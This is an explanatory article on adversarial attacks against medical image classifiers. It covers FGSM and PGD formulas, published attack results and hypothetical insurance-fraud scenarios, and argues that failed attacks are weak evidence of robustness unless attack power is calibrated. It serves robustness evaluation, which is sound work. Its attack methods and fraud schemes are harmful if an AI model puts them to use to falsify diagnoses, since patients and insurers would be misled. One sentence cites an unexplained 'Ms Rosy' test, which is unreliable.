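# What weak adversarial attacks can show about the robustness of medical imaging AI

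## Diagnostic image classifiers, adversarial examples and claims of robustness

Medical imaging AI is software that analyses X-rays, scans, retinal photographs and other medical images to diagnose patients or help doctors do so. Much of it consists of classifiers, which sort images into a few categories, such as "pneumothorax" (air around the lung, which can make it collapse) or "no finding". An adversarial attack searches for a small change to an image that makes the classifier assign the wrong category. Researchers use these attacks as tests, and a successful attack reveals a weakness. If the attack fails, the classifier may be robust, meaning that no such change exists, or the search may have been poor, and a table of results can look the same in both cases.

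### From image to diagnosis

A classifier receives an image as an array of numbers, one for each pixel, or three for each pixel of a colour photograph. The classifier is usually a convolutional neural network. According to the digital health glossary of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, small filters in such a network slide across the image and pick out simple patterns such as edges, and further layers combine these into more complex ones. The last layer produces one score for each category. The softmax formula turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, which developers usually read as probabilities. The software then reports the category with the highest number, or it reports disease whenever the number for disease passes a chosen threshold.

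A loss is a number that measures how badly the network's output fits the correct label. The common choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. For a film that shows a pneumothorax, the loss is about 0.05 if the network gives that label a probability of 0.95, and about 3 if the probability is 0.05.

The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes. During training, developers compute the slopes with respect to the network's internal parameters and adjust those parameters step by step to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and computes the slopes with respect to the image. Each pixel then has its own slope, the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Backpropagation, the routine used in training, computes all these slopes in a single pass, so anyone who has a copy of the network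 can find out with little computation which way to change each pixel to make the diagnosis worse.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave an influential account of why tiny changes to an image can be enough to fool a classifier. Suppose a classifier only multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts each of $n$ pixels by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. With invented but plausible values of $m = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, the total for a 224 by 224 image (50,176 pixels) moves by about 10. In a two-category classifier, a shift of that size against the correct category lowers its probability from 0.95 to below 0.001. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels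 out, and would typically move the total by about 0.045 if the weights were all of equal size. Deep networks are not linear, but the paper argued that they behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way.

### Adversarial examples, budgets and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong although the correct label has not changed. The last condition matters: if the alteration erases the lesion, a verdict of "healthy" is no longer a mistake about that image. Researchers usually try to meet the condition by keeping the change small. In the formal version that Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, set out, an altered image $x'$ counts as an adversarial example of the original $x$ if the model misclassifies it and

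$$\mathcal{D}(x, x') \leq \epsilon .$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a rule for measuring the difference between two images, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change that the attack may make. The most common rule for images is the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which measures the largest change to any single pixel. Under this norm, an attacker may alter every pixel, as long as no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$.

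The budget is part of the threat model, the stated assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows, can reach and may change. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a terminology report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), likewise sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In medicine, an attacker often gains from only one kind of error. A surgeon who wants to bill for an unnecessary operation gains if the software classifies a benign mole as malignant, but not if it classifies a malignant mole as benign. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness tends to be either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute, since an attacker with no limits can always replace the whole image.

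For a given threat model, true robust accuracy is the share of images that a classifier gets right under every allowed change. Testers usually can't compute it by trying every change, because there are too many. Even if each pixel of a 224 by 224 greyscale image can only keep its value or shift by one grey level, the number of possible variants has almost 24,000 digits. Testers instead run a particular attack and report accuracy under attack, the share of images that the classifier still gets right afterwards. Suppose a classifier gets 95 of 100 images right, and an attack makes it misclassify 35 of those. Accuracy under attack is 60%. If the attack missed allowed changes that would cause errors on another 30 images, true robust accuracy is only 30%. Accuracy under attack can therefore be higher than true robust accuracy on the same images, but never lower.

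### The fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent

Two attacks recur throughout the medical literature, and both try to find the allowed change $\delta$ that makes the loss as large as possible. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, makes the attempt in one step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right).$$

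In this formula, $x$ is the original image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's parameters and $L$ the loss. $\nabla_x$ is the gradient with respect to the image, and $\operatorname{sign}$ replaces each entry of the gradient with $+1$ if it is positive, $-1$ if it is negative and 0 if it is zero. Each pixel with a nonzero gradient therefore moves up or down by the full budget. The attacker then clips any value outside the valid range, such as 0 to 255 for an 8-bit image. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, includes this clipping step in its description.

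This single step is the best possible attack on a linear classifier, but it is only a guess for a deep network, because the slopes at the original image may change a short distance away. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than to produce the best result.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. With the current image marked in the gradient, their formula reads

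$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\!\left(x^{t} + \alpha \, \operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right).$$

The image after $t$ steps is $x^t$, and $\alpha$ is the step size, usually smaller than $\epsilon$. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed changes, and the projection $\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}$ moves any image outside the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. Under the $\ell_\infty$ rule, it resets any pixel that differs from its original value by more than $\epsilon$ to the nearest value within that limit. How well PGD searches depends on the number of steps and starting points.

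Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024) write in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* that PGD yields the worst-case example. Mądry and colleagues found PGD very effective in their experiments, but wrote that one can never be certain that a given attack has found the most harmful change. Only the second claim is accurate for deep networks, because their loss has many local maxima and an attack may stop at a low one.

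FGSM and PGD as written need the network's gradients. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model's internals, including those gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker has access only to the model's outputs, or to a substitute model used to prepare images in the hope that they also fool the real one. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack against the whole defended system. Usage is loose, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) criticises papers for using the same word for different threat models, so readers have to check what access the attacker had.

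### How the concern reached medicine

Research on adversarial examples concentrated on everyday photographs until 2018, when *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, by Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, reported attacks on three medical classifiers. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019) cites this paper and a 2018 study by Paschali and colleagues as the recent research on adversarial examples in medical images.

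Finlayson and colleagues built three classifiers, which detected diabetic retinopathy serious enough for referral in photographs of the retina, pneumothorax in chest X-rays, and melanoma in magnified photographs of skin lesions. For each, they took ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network already trained on everyday photographs, and trained it further on public medical data. None of the classifiers had any defence. The PGD attack ran for 20 steps with $\epsilon = 0.02$, which is about five grey levels out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. (The text defines $\epsilon$ as the largest permitted change, but the printed formula also uses it where Mądry and colleagues have the step size $\alpha$.) A second attack placed a visible patch on the image. The team optimised the patch over the whole training set and over many positions and rotations, so that the same patch would work on any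 image. For the black-box versions, they prepared the attack on a separately trained network of the same architecture and then applied it to the target.

| Images given to the classifier | Retina, accuracy | Chest X-ray, accuracy | Skin, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, white-box | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| PGD, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Optimised patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
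| Optimised patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.37% |

The white-box PGD attack made the classifier misclassify every test image, with an average confidence score of 100%. The authors judged the changes to the images invisible to the eye.

Much of the paper concerns who might want to fool a medical classifier. Suppose an insurer pays for the removal of a mole only if a classifier confirms melanoma. A dishonest dermatologist could add adversarial noise to pictures of harmless moles, preferably borderline ones on which human reviewers disagree. A company running a drug trial could alter the scans on which software measures tumour size. An insurer could add noise to mildly positive retinal images to reduce the number of operations it must cover. Finlayson and colleagues argue that a fraudster might have reason to use adversarial noise rather than submit somebody else's picture, because retinal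 images, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints. An insurer could therefore check that they come from the right patient, and the noise would leave those personal features in place.

*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019), published in *Science*, brought the argument to a wider audience. It put medical fraud at $250 billion a year and described some billing practices, such as systematically using codes for costlier services than the patient received, as an existing and less technical form of the same behaviour. It also said that sophisticated adversarial attacks had not yet turned up in health care.

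The scenarios were hypothetical, and the targets were undefended research models from 2018, not commercial products. The experiments did show that a model can be highly accurate on ordinary medical images and still fail completely under attack. *Adversarial artificial intelligence in radiology* (Dietrich, Gong and Patlas, 2025) still describes radiology systems as vulnerable to attacks that radiologists may be unable to see.

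### Adversarial robustness and ordinary robustness

A manufacturer who calls a device robust often means that it stays accurate under ordinary variation, not that it withstands adversarial attacks. Hospitals use different scanners and settings, images may be noisy or slightly rotated, and the patients in one region may differ from those who supplied the training data. Device validation usually tests whether accuracy survives such differences. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics*, a guide to validating diagnostic AI for animals, calls this natural robustness. It gives the example of a lymphoma classifier trained on samples from a referral centre and then sent to rural practices, where the equipment, the staff and the frequency of the disease are all different. Adversarial robustness concerns changes that somebody has chosen because they do harm.

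The medical literature uses the word "robustness" for several different concepts. Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025) reviewed 274 studies in *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* and found eight. The most common was robustness to changes in the input that are mostly accidental. Robustness to adversarial attacks was a separate concept, which appeared only in deep learning applications, and in 15% of those. In *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) examined more than 50 large general-purpose biomedical models. About 31% had no robustness assessment. The most common evidence of robustness, given for a third of the models, was consistent performance across several datasets.

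Evidence that a classifier withstands ordinary disturbances, such as random noise, does not show that it withstands adversarial examples. In tests on handwritten digits by Goodfellow and colleagues, a network with no special training misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images. Training on images with random noise of the same maximum size made little difference, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two types of noise, whereas training on adversarial examples reduced the rate to 17.9%. Random testing can also miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure.

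Robustness to perturbations within a small budget gives little assurance about a new scanner, which may change the contrast of a whole image by far more than a typical $\epsilon$. A successful attack also does not show that a device is unreliable in daily use, because, as Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues stress, adversarial noise has a near-zero probability of arising by chance. Xian and colleagues go further and doubt that adversarial tests should take priority, because nothing guarantees that the images these tests produce resemble anything a clinic would meet. They would rather start from the scanner artefacts and patient differences that matter for a given task. That is a reasonable way to allocate testing effort when no one has a motive to cheat, but it does not support a claim that a device can withstand deliberate attack.

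### When an attack fails

In a control that the table above omits, Finlayson and colleagues' 2018 experiments also tested patches made from natural images, at the same scale as the optimised patches. They chose those that the classifier had most confidently assigned to the category they wanted it to report. These patches reduced accuracy on chest X-rays only from 94.9% to 92.1%, whereas the optimised white-box patch reduced it to 0%. The control result alone would wrongly suggest that the classifier withstands patches.

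Even the 92.1% overstates how well the model performed. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased image scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Under the natural patch, it fell from 0.937 to 0.539. The classifier could barely tell the two groups apart, and accuracy probably stayed high only because most of the test films showed no pneumothorax.

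Finlayson and colleagues tested both kinds of patch and reported both measures, but a buyer, regulator or journal reader may have only one attack and one accuracy figure. What can they conclude when a paper or manufacturer reports that an attack failed?

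## What a failed attack proves and what it does not

A failed attack sets only an upper limit on a classifier's true robust accuracy, which could still be zero. The failure can nonetheless be evidence of robustness, and that evidence is stronger the more likely the same attack was to succeed against a vulnerable classifier.

### Accuracy under attack as an upper bound

Suppose a tester has $N$ images, $x_1$ to $x_N$, with correct labels $y_1$ to $y_N$, and the threat model allows a set $\mathcal{S}_\epsilon$ of changes at budget $\epsilon$. The true robust accuracy of a classifier $f$ is

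$$R(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i \ \text{for every}\ \delta\in\mathcal{S}_\epsilon\right].$$

The bold $\mathbf{1}$ stands for 1 when the statement in brackets holds and for 0 when it does not. An attack $A$ ends with a single change $\delta_i^A$ for each image, the most harmful one it has found, so accuracy under attack is

$$R_A(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[f(x_i+\delta_i^A)=y_i\right].$$

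A classifier that gets an image right under every allowed change also gets it right under the attack's change, because that change is one of the allowed ones. Every image that adds to $R$ therefore adds to $R_A$ as well, and

$$R_A(\epsilon) \geq R(\epsilon).$$

The proof requires only that the attack stay within the budget. It holds for PGD with a thousand steps, and also for an "attack" that returns every image unchanged, for which $R_A$ is ordinary accuracy.

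A tester with several attacks can tighten the bound by counting an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) shows how loose a single bound can be. Against one published defence, the PGD attack from the original evaluation left accuracy at 32.32%. A self-tuning version of PGD left 8.16%, and a different attack left 0.71%. All three are valid upper bounds, but a reader who saw only the first might have believed that about a third of the images were safe.

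A successful attack is a proof by example. Anyone with access to the classifier can give it the altered image, check that no pixel has changed by more than the allowed amount and see the wrong diagnosis, although a radiologist may have to confirm that the right diagnosis has not changed. A failed attack produces no such example to check. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) describes a medium-sized network that reads handwritten digits. PGD, with 200 steps and 10 random restarts, found no change within the budget that made the network misread one image of an eight. The researchers then used an exact solver, which can search the whole set of allowed changes instead of following slopes through it, and found a change within the same budget that made the network read the eight as a two.

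That image was not an isolated case. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) applied an exact solver to networks that classify digits and small photographs. The solver found an adversarial example for every image on which PGD had succeeded, and for some on which PGD had failed. For two of the networks, it determined whether each test image had an adversarial example, which gives $R(\epsilon)$ exactly. For the others, it ran out of time on some images. Exhaustive search becomes far harder as networks grow, so testers of large diagnostic models generally have to rely on attacks or on certificates, which bound $R$ from below.

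### Failure as evidence

Doctors treat a negative laboratory test as evidence, but not proof, that a patient does not have a disease. They weigh it by the test's sensitivity, the probability that the test is positive when the patient has the disease. The equivalent for an attack is attack power, $s$, the probability that the attack exposes a system that is not robust.

To use it, a tester needs a claim definite enough to be false. Let the claim be that true robust accuracy on the test images is at least 80%, and let the classifier pass if accuracy under attack is at least 80%. A robust classifier always passes, by the inequality above. A classifier that is not robust passes only if the attack fails to expose it, which happens with probability $1-s$. The likelihood ratio compares the two:

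$$\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{robust})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{not robust})} = \frac{1}{1-s}.$$

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of robustness before the test by this ratio to give the odds afterwards. A reader who starts with a 20% probability of robustness has odds of 1 to 4. If $s = 0.3$, the ratio is about 1.4 and the probability rises to about 26%. If $s = 0.95$, the ratio is 20, the odds become 5 to 1 and the probability rises to about 83%.

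| Attack power $s$ | Likelihood ratio | Probability of robustness after a pass, starting from 5% | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 7% | 26% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10% | 33% | 67% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 51% | 83% | 95% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 84% | 96% | 99% |

The 20% is only an illustration, but a low starting point seems right because, according to Carlini and colleagues, other researchers quickly refute most papers that propose defences. Starting from 20%, a reader who wants to be 95% sure needs an attack with a power of nearly 0.99.

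The value of $s$ depends on the claim as well as on the attack. A classifier with a true robust accuracy of 5% is so far below the 80% mark that a mediocre attack will probably expose it. One with a true robust accuracy of 78% will pass unless the attack fools more than 20 of the 22 vulnerable images in every hundred. The $s$ in the formula is an average over all the ways the claim could be false, weighted by how plausible each is.

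### How weak attacks produced high scores

In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) call the gap between $R_A$ and $R$ the model's obscurity to that attack. A model with high obscurity has many adversarial examples that the attack fails to find. They warn that developers, who can't compute $R$, judge a defence by $R_A$ and so may end up with a model that is good at defeating one search. For a new defence, they recommend asking whether the evaluation would detect adversarial inputs if the model had any, which amounts to asking for $s$.

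They tested the argument on five defences for everyday photographs. Two of their attacks matter here, PGD, which they ran through the whole defended system, and SPSA, which needs no gradients. SPSA nudges every pixel up or down at random, runs the model on the nudged image and on a copy with the nudges reversed, and uses the difference in output to estimate which way the loss slopes. The average of many such estimates can guide an attack through a defence whose true gradients are missing or useless.

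| Defence | Budget (grey levels out of 255) | Accuracy in the original type of evaluation | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning the image with a generative model | 8 | 75% | 10% or less |
| JPEG compression | 2 | 15% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 2 | 36% | about 1% |
| Denoising network | 2 | 75% | 0% |
| Adversarial training (training on PGD images) | 8 | 47% | 51% |

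The denoising network had won a public competition, where it held up well against more than 100 black-box attacks. In their own "white-box" test, its developers created adversarial images using the classifier alone, then gave them to the defended system. Uesato and colleagues ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier together, and accuracy fell to zero.

The team chose its five examples to illustrate an argument, so the four failures do not estimate how often defences fail. But the team had judged in advance, from their design, that those four were likely to have a large gap, and it had not suspected adversarial training. This gives some reason to think a tester can judge $s$ partly from how a defence works, before anyone has built a better attack.

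### Why a second attack may add little

A hundred failed attacks would be overwhelming evidence of robustness if each had a separate chance of exposing a non-robust system. Two attacks are independent here if the failure of one against a non-robust system does not change the chance that the other succeeds. If each has a power of 0.5, a non-robust system survives both with probability $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. The likelihood ratio is then 4, which raises a 20% prior probability of robustness to 50%.

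Now suppose the second attack is a variant of the first and catches only 10% of the non-robust systems that the first missed. A non-robust system survives both with probability $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$, so the ratio is about 2.2. Surviving the first attack raised the probability that the system is robust from 20% to 33%, and surviving the variant raises it to 36%.

Running more variants of an attack doesn't necessarily strengthen the evidence that a system is robust. Suppose a fifth of non-robust systems have a feature that defeats every attack in the set, perhaps because all of the attacks follow gradients and the system hides them. Then, however many attacks the tester runs, the result that all of them fail can be at most 5 times as likely for a robust system as for a non-robust one. A reader who initially gave the system a 20% chance of being robust can't raise that estimate above about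 56%.

Close agreement between two attacks can be ambiguous. On the adversarially trained network, SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. There may have been few adversarial examples left to find, or both attacks may have missed the same ones. Uesato and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, citing other evidence that PGD comes close to the worst case on differentiable classifiers, but they call their result far from conclusive. The comparison still provides some evidence of robustness, because SPSA had already found adversarial examples that other attacks had missed in two of the other defences.

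### Sampling error is a separate problem

A finite test set adds its own uncertainty. Suppose an attack fails on all 200 X-rays tested. If its success rate on such X-rays in general were $p$, the probability of seeing no successes would be $(1-p)^{200}$, which drops below 5% once $p$ exceeds about 1.5%. The tester can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that this attack succeeds on fewer than about 1.5% of such X-rays. (Dividing 3 by the number of images gives approximately the same limit.) The calculation assumes that the images are independent draws from the population of interest, so 200 slices from ten patients' scans would support only a much weaker conclusion.

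The 1.5% limit applies only to that attack. A better attack might succeed on 90% of the same 200 X-rays without contradicting it. Testing 2,000 images with no successes would lower the limit to 0.15%, but the better attack could still succeed on 90%. Uesato and colleagues point out that error on an ordinary test set is an unbiased estimate of the true error rate, so a larger test set brings it closer to the true rate. Error under a particular attack is a downwardly biased estimate of error under the strongest possible attack, and adding images does not reduce that bias. A narrow confidence interval around accuracy under attack therefore shows only that accuracy against that particular attack has been measured precisely.

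### Severe testing

The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo has built a general account of evidence on similar reasoning. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), she holds that agreement between data and a claim is worthless if the method was practically guaranteed to produce agreement and had little or no ability to find flaws. She calls such cases "bad evidence, no test". On her account, a claim gains support when it survives a test that was highly capable of finding it false.

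Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, state this as two conditions. The data must agree with the claim, and the test must have had a very high probability of producing a worse fit if the claim were false. For a claim of robustness, the failed attack meets the first condition, and $s$ is the probability in the second. They trace the idea to Jerzy Neyman, one of the founders of hypothesis testing, who thought it "a little rash" to treat a hypothesis as confirmed because a test had failed to reject it. He first wanted to know the test's power, which is its chance of detecting an error. He saw no confirmation if that chance was extremely slim, but said a power above 0.95 would have changed the situation radically.

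Their account also explains why a result can support a modest claim much better than an ambitious one. In their example, a test with 100 measurements reports a problem only if the sample average exceeds 12.4. The average is 12.3, so the test reports no problem, and someone might conclude that the true mean is at most 12.1. But if the true mean were 12.1, the average would exceed 12.3 only 16% of the time, so the result is poor evidence for that claim. The same data support the claim that the mean is at most 13 with a severity of 0.9997.

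Similar reasoning applies to attacks. Suppose an attack fools the classifier on 15 of 100 images it originally got right, and the tester has good reason to believe the attack finds at least half of the vulnerable images. Then at most 30 of the images are vulnerable, and the tester can claim a true robust accuracy of at least 70% on those 100 images, rather than the 85% measured under attack.

Mayo criticises tests that rest on likelihood ratios, and her objections apply to careless uses of the formula above. One of her objections in *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025) is to comparing a claim with a rival that leaves out other possibilities. A single white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, so it favours "90% of swans are white" by an infinite ratio, even though nobody has tested whether the figure is 90% or 30%. A tester makes the same mistake by comparing "robust" with "vulnerable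 to PGD". PGD's failure may be strong evidence against that rival without being evidence against vulnerability to patches or to a better search. The formula avoids the problem only if $s$ covers every way in which the claim could be false under the threat model.

Her other objection is about selection. Suppose a developer tests five defences, none of them robust, against an attack of power 0.8 and publishes whichever survives. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one survives is $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67%. The published result looks as if it came from a test with a power of 0.8, but the whole procedure had only a 33% chance of breaking all five defences. Readers can put the lower figure into the likelihood ratio only if they know about the other four attempts.

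Even when both methods use the same $s$, they measure different things. A manufacturer who is 95% sure that its product is robust before the test will be 96% sure after an attack with a power of 0.3 has failed. In Mayo's terms, the claim may be probable but is still poorly tested. A regulator has no reason to adopt the manufacturer's prior and would learn more from the evidence about $s$.

### Estimating attack power

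Mayo illustrates severe testing with bathroom scales. Three scales all show three extra pounds when she holds three one-pound books, so she trusts them when they all show that she has gained about four pounds. Testers can calibrate an attack the same way, by running it on models they know are vulnerable.

*AttackBench* (2024) does this on a large scale. It runs attacks under identical conditions on a collection of robust and non-robust models, and ranks the attacks by how small a change they need to fool each model and how many queries they use. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) explains that the motive is that many robustness tests rely on mismatched models, unverified code and unequal amounts of computation. For small networks, an even better yardstick is the smallest change that fools the network. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017)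 used an exact solver to look for that change, and then measured how much larger a standard attack's changes were.

Calibrating an attack on other models can overestimate its strength against a defence, which may contain a component that makes the attack fail. PGD fooled the undefended classifiers of Finlayson and colleagues on every image, but this does not show that $s = 1$ for a defended model. Zimmermann and colleagues stress that an attack's strength depends on the defence. They therefore build the vulnerable model out of the defence itself.

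Most classifiers consist of many layers that turn an image into a list of features, and a last layer that turns the features into scores. The test keeps the feature layers and replaces the last one. For each image, the tester makes random altered copies, some well inside the budget and at least one exactly at its edge. The tester then trains a new last layer to output 0 for the original and the inner copies, and 1 for the copies at the edge. If the new layer separates them perfectly, every copy at the edge is an adversarial example for the new classifier, because it is within the budget and gets a different output from the original. (If it can't, the tester skips the image.) Next, the tester runs the attack from the original evaluation on the new classifier. The test score is the share of images for which the attack finds an adversarial example. A perfect attack would score 1, because every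 image that wasn't skipped has at least one.

A planted example may be too easy to find, so the tester also tries about as many random changes as the attack made queries to the model. If random changes succeed about as often as the attack, a high score is little evidence that the attack is strong. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest version of the test, making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds, and then checking that random search does much worse.

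They applied the test to 13 peer-reviewed defences and set the pass mark at 0.95. The original evaluations of 11 defences failed. Later attacks had already broken nine of these defences, and the team broke the other two. The original attack on one of those two had scored 0.04 because a programming error let some of the model's internal statistics change while the attack was running. Fixing the error and using 75 PGD steps instead of 20 raised the score to 1.0 and reduced the defence's accuracy under attack from 60.15% to 1% or less.

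The other defence used a detector. For such systems, the test has two versions. In the first, the detector accepts the planted example. In the second, the detector rejects it, and the attack has to find an image that sets the detector off. An attack that ignores the detector will tend to fail at least one version. The original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63. An attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99, and reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%. An accuracy of 99% under attack may mean only that the attack was not working, whereas in Ms Rosy's kind of test, a result further from the alarm threshold is better evidence that nothing is wrong.

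The test score is not an estimate of $s$, and it can mislead in both directions. Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack was sound, but the original researchers had aimed it away from the classifier's own answer instead of the correct label, so on some images it turned a wrong answer into a right one. The test could not detect this mistake because the planted classifier is always right about the original image. In the other, random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time, and the team could not make the test harder. Four improved attacks failed the test but still broke the defences they targeted. All 13 defences assumed the $\ell_\infty$ rule, so the results provide little evidence about patches or other kinds of change.

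A low score is still a good reason to disregard a failed attack. Zimmermann and colleagues compare a robustness evaluation to a mathematical proof, which a referee may reject because it contains an error, without showing that the theorem is false. On this view, a reviewer can reject the evidence for robustness by showing that the attack can't find planted examples, and doesn't need to break the classifier as well.

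### The objection that attack power is unknown

A sceptic may object that this arithmetic is useless because nobody ever knows $s$. Some non-robust systems have weaknesses that no one has yet learned to find, and no calibration can account for them.

A reader who is unsure of an attack's power can account for that uncertainty by averaging $s$ over the values they consider possible. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that an attack has a power of 0.95, and thinks there is a 10% chance that a bug has disabled it completely. The average is 0.855 and the likelihood ratio is about 6.9, so a prior of 20% rises to 63% instead of 83%. Even if the working attack never missed, the 10% chance of a bug would limit the ratio to 10 and the probability to about 71%. A planted-example test is valuable mainly because it can reduce that 10%, and it takes much less work than inventing a better attack.

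The objection weakens high estimates of $s$ more than low ones. A score of 0.04 on planted examples is almost enough to reject an evaluation. No score can establish that $s$ is 0.99, so claims that need power that high will always rest partly on judgement. If a report gives no grounds for any value of $s$, the reader can't tell whether to raise a prior of 20% to 26% or to 83%.

An estimate of $s$ also holds only for the budget $\epsilon$ at which the tester made it. In the comparison with the exact solver, PGD missed adversarial examples on a larger share of images at larger $\epsilon$.

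## Perturbation budgets and what they mean for a medical image

Tests on everyday photographs often use a perturbation budget of $\epsilon = 8/255$. For a medical image, that figure means little unless the tester specifies how the change is measured and what one unit of pixel value represents. On a CT scan, a change of 8/255 can be smaller than the scanner's noise or large enough to erase a faint lesion.

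### Measures of change

Let $\delta$ be the change to an image with $d$ pixel values. The three usual measures are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_0 = \text{the number of } i \text{ with } \delta_i \neq 0 .$$

An $\ell_\infty$ budget caps the change to each value separately. An $\ell_2$ budget limits the total change, so the attacker can make faint changes everywhere or large changes in a few places. An $\ell_0$ budget limits how many values change, but not by how much.

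If no value moves by more than $\epsilon$, the sum of squares is at most $d\epsilon^2$, so

$$\|\delta\|_2 \leq \epsilon\sqrt{d}.$$

FGSM comes close to the largest $\ell_2$ change that an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$ permits, because it moves almost every pixel by the full $\epsilon$. The same budget permits a larger $\ell_2$ change in a larger image, or in a colour image with three values per pixel, because there are more values to change.

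| Image | Pixel values $d$ | Largest $\ell_2$ change at $\epsilon = 8/255$ |
|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 1.7 |
| 224 × 224, grey | 50,176 | 7.0 |
| 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 12.2 |
| 512 × 512, grey | 262,144 | 16.1 |

An $\ell_2$ budget has the opposite problem, because the same budget allows less change per pixel in a larger image. Carlini and colleagues use a budget of 1.5 in an example of what someone might claim for a defence. Spread evenly over a 32 by 32 colour photograph, it allows every value to change by about seven grey levels out of 255. Over a 224 by 224 colour photograph, it allows a change of only about one level.

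The measures also permit different kinds of change. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 7.0 on the grey 224 by 224 image, an attacker could change every pixel by about 8/255, or change only a 7 by 7 block from black to white. A block that size could hide or imitate a small lesion. Robustness to every $\ell_\infty$ change up to 8/255 does not guarantee robustness to such a block.

Some papers measure perturbations relative to the size of the image. *Now You See It, Now You Dont* (2021), a study of software that reads tissue slides, expresses its $\ell_2$ limit as a root mean squared difference and its $\ell_0$ limit as a proportion of pixels. These limits don't grow with the image, but a reader who mistakes the root mean square for an ordinary $\ell_2$ norm will underestimate the limit by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of values in the image.

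### Eight grey levels on a CT scan

CT scanners record density in Hounsfield units (HU), on a scale where water is 0 and air is about −1,000. Before the scan reaches a classifier, software usually selects a range of densities, called a window, and rescales it to run from 0 to 1. Anything below the window becomes 0 and anything above it becomes 1. With a window 1,500 HU wide, which suits the lungs, a budget of 8/255 is $1{,}500 \times 8/255 \approx 47$ HU. With a 400 HU window, which suits soft tissue, it is about 12.5 HU.

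Image noise gives a sense of scale. Radiologists and physicists usually measure it as the standard deviation of the HU values in a region that should be uniform. *Improved precision of noise estimation in CT with a volume-based approach* reports a median noise inside the windpipe of 21 HU at the regular dose and 33 HU at an ultra-low dose, in chest scans of 49 patients with chronic lung disease. Other scans have much less noise, and *Evaluation of Radiation Dose and Image Quality in Clinical Routine Protocols* quotes a range of 3.5 to 5.7 HU across scanners and protocols.

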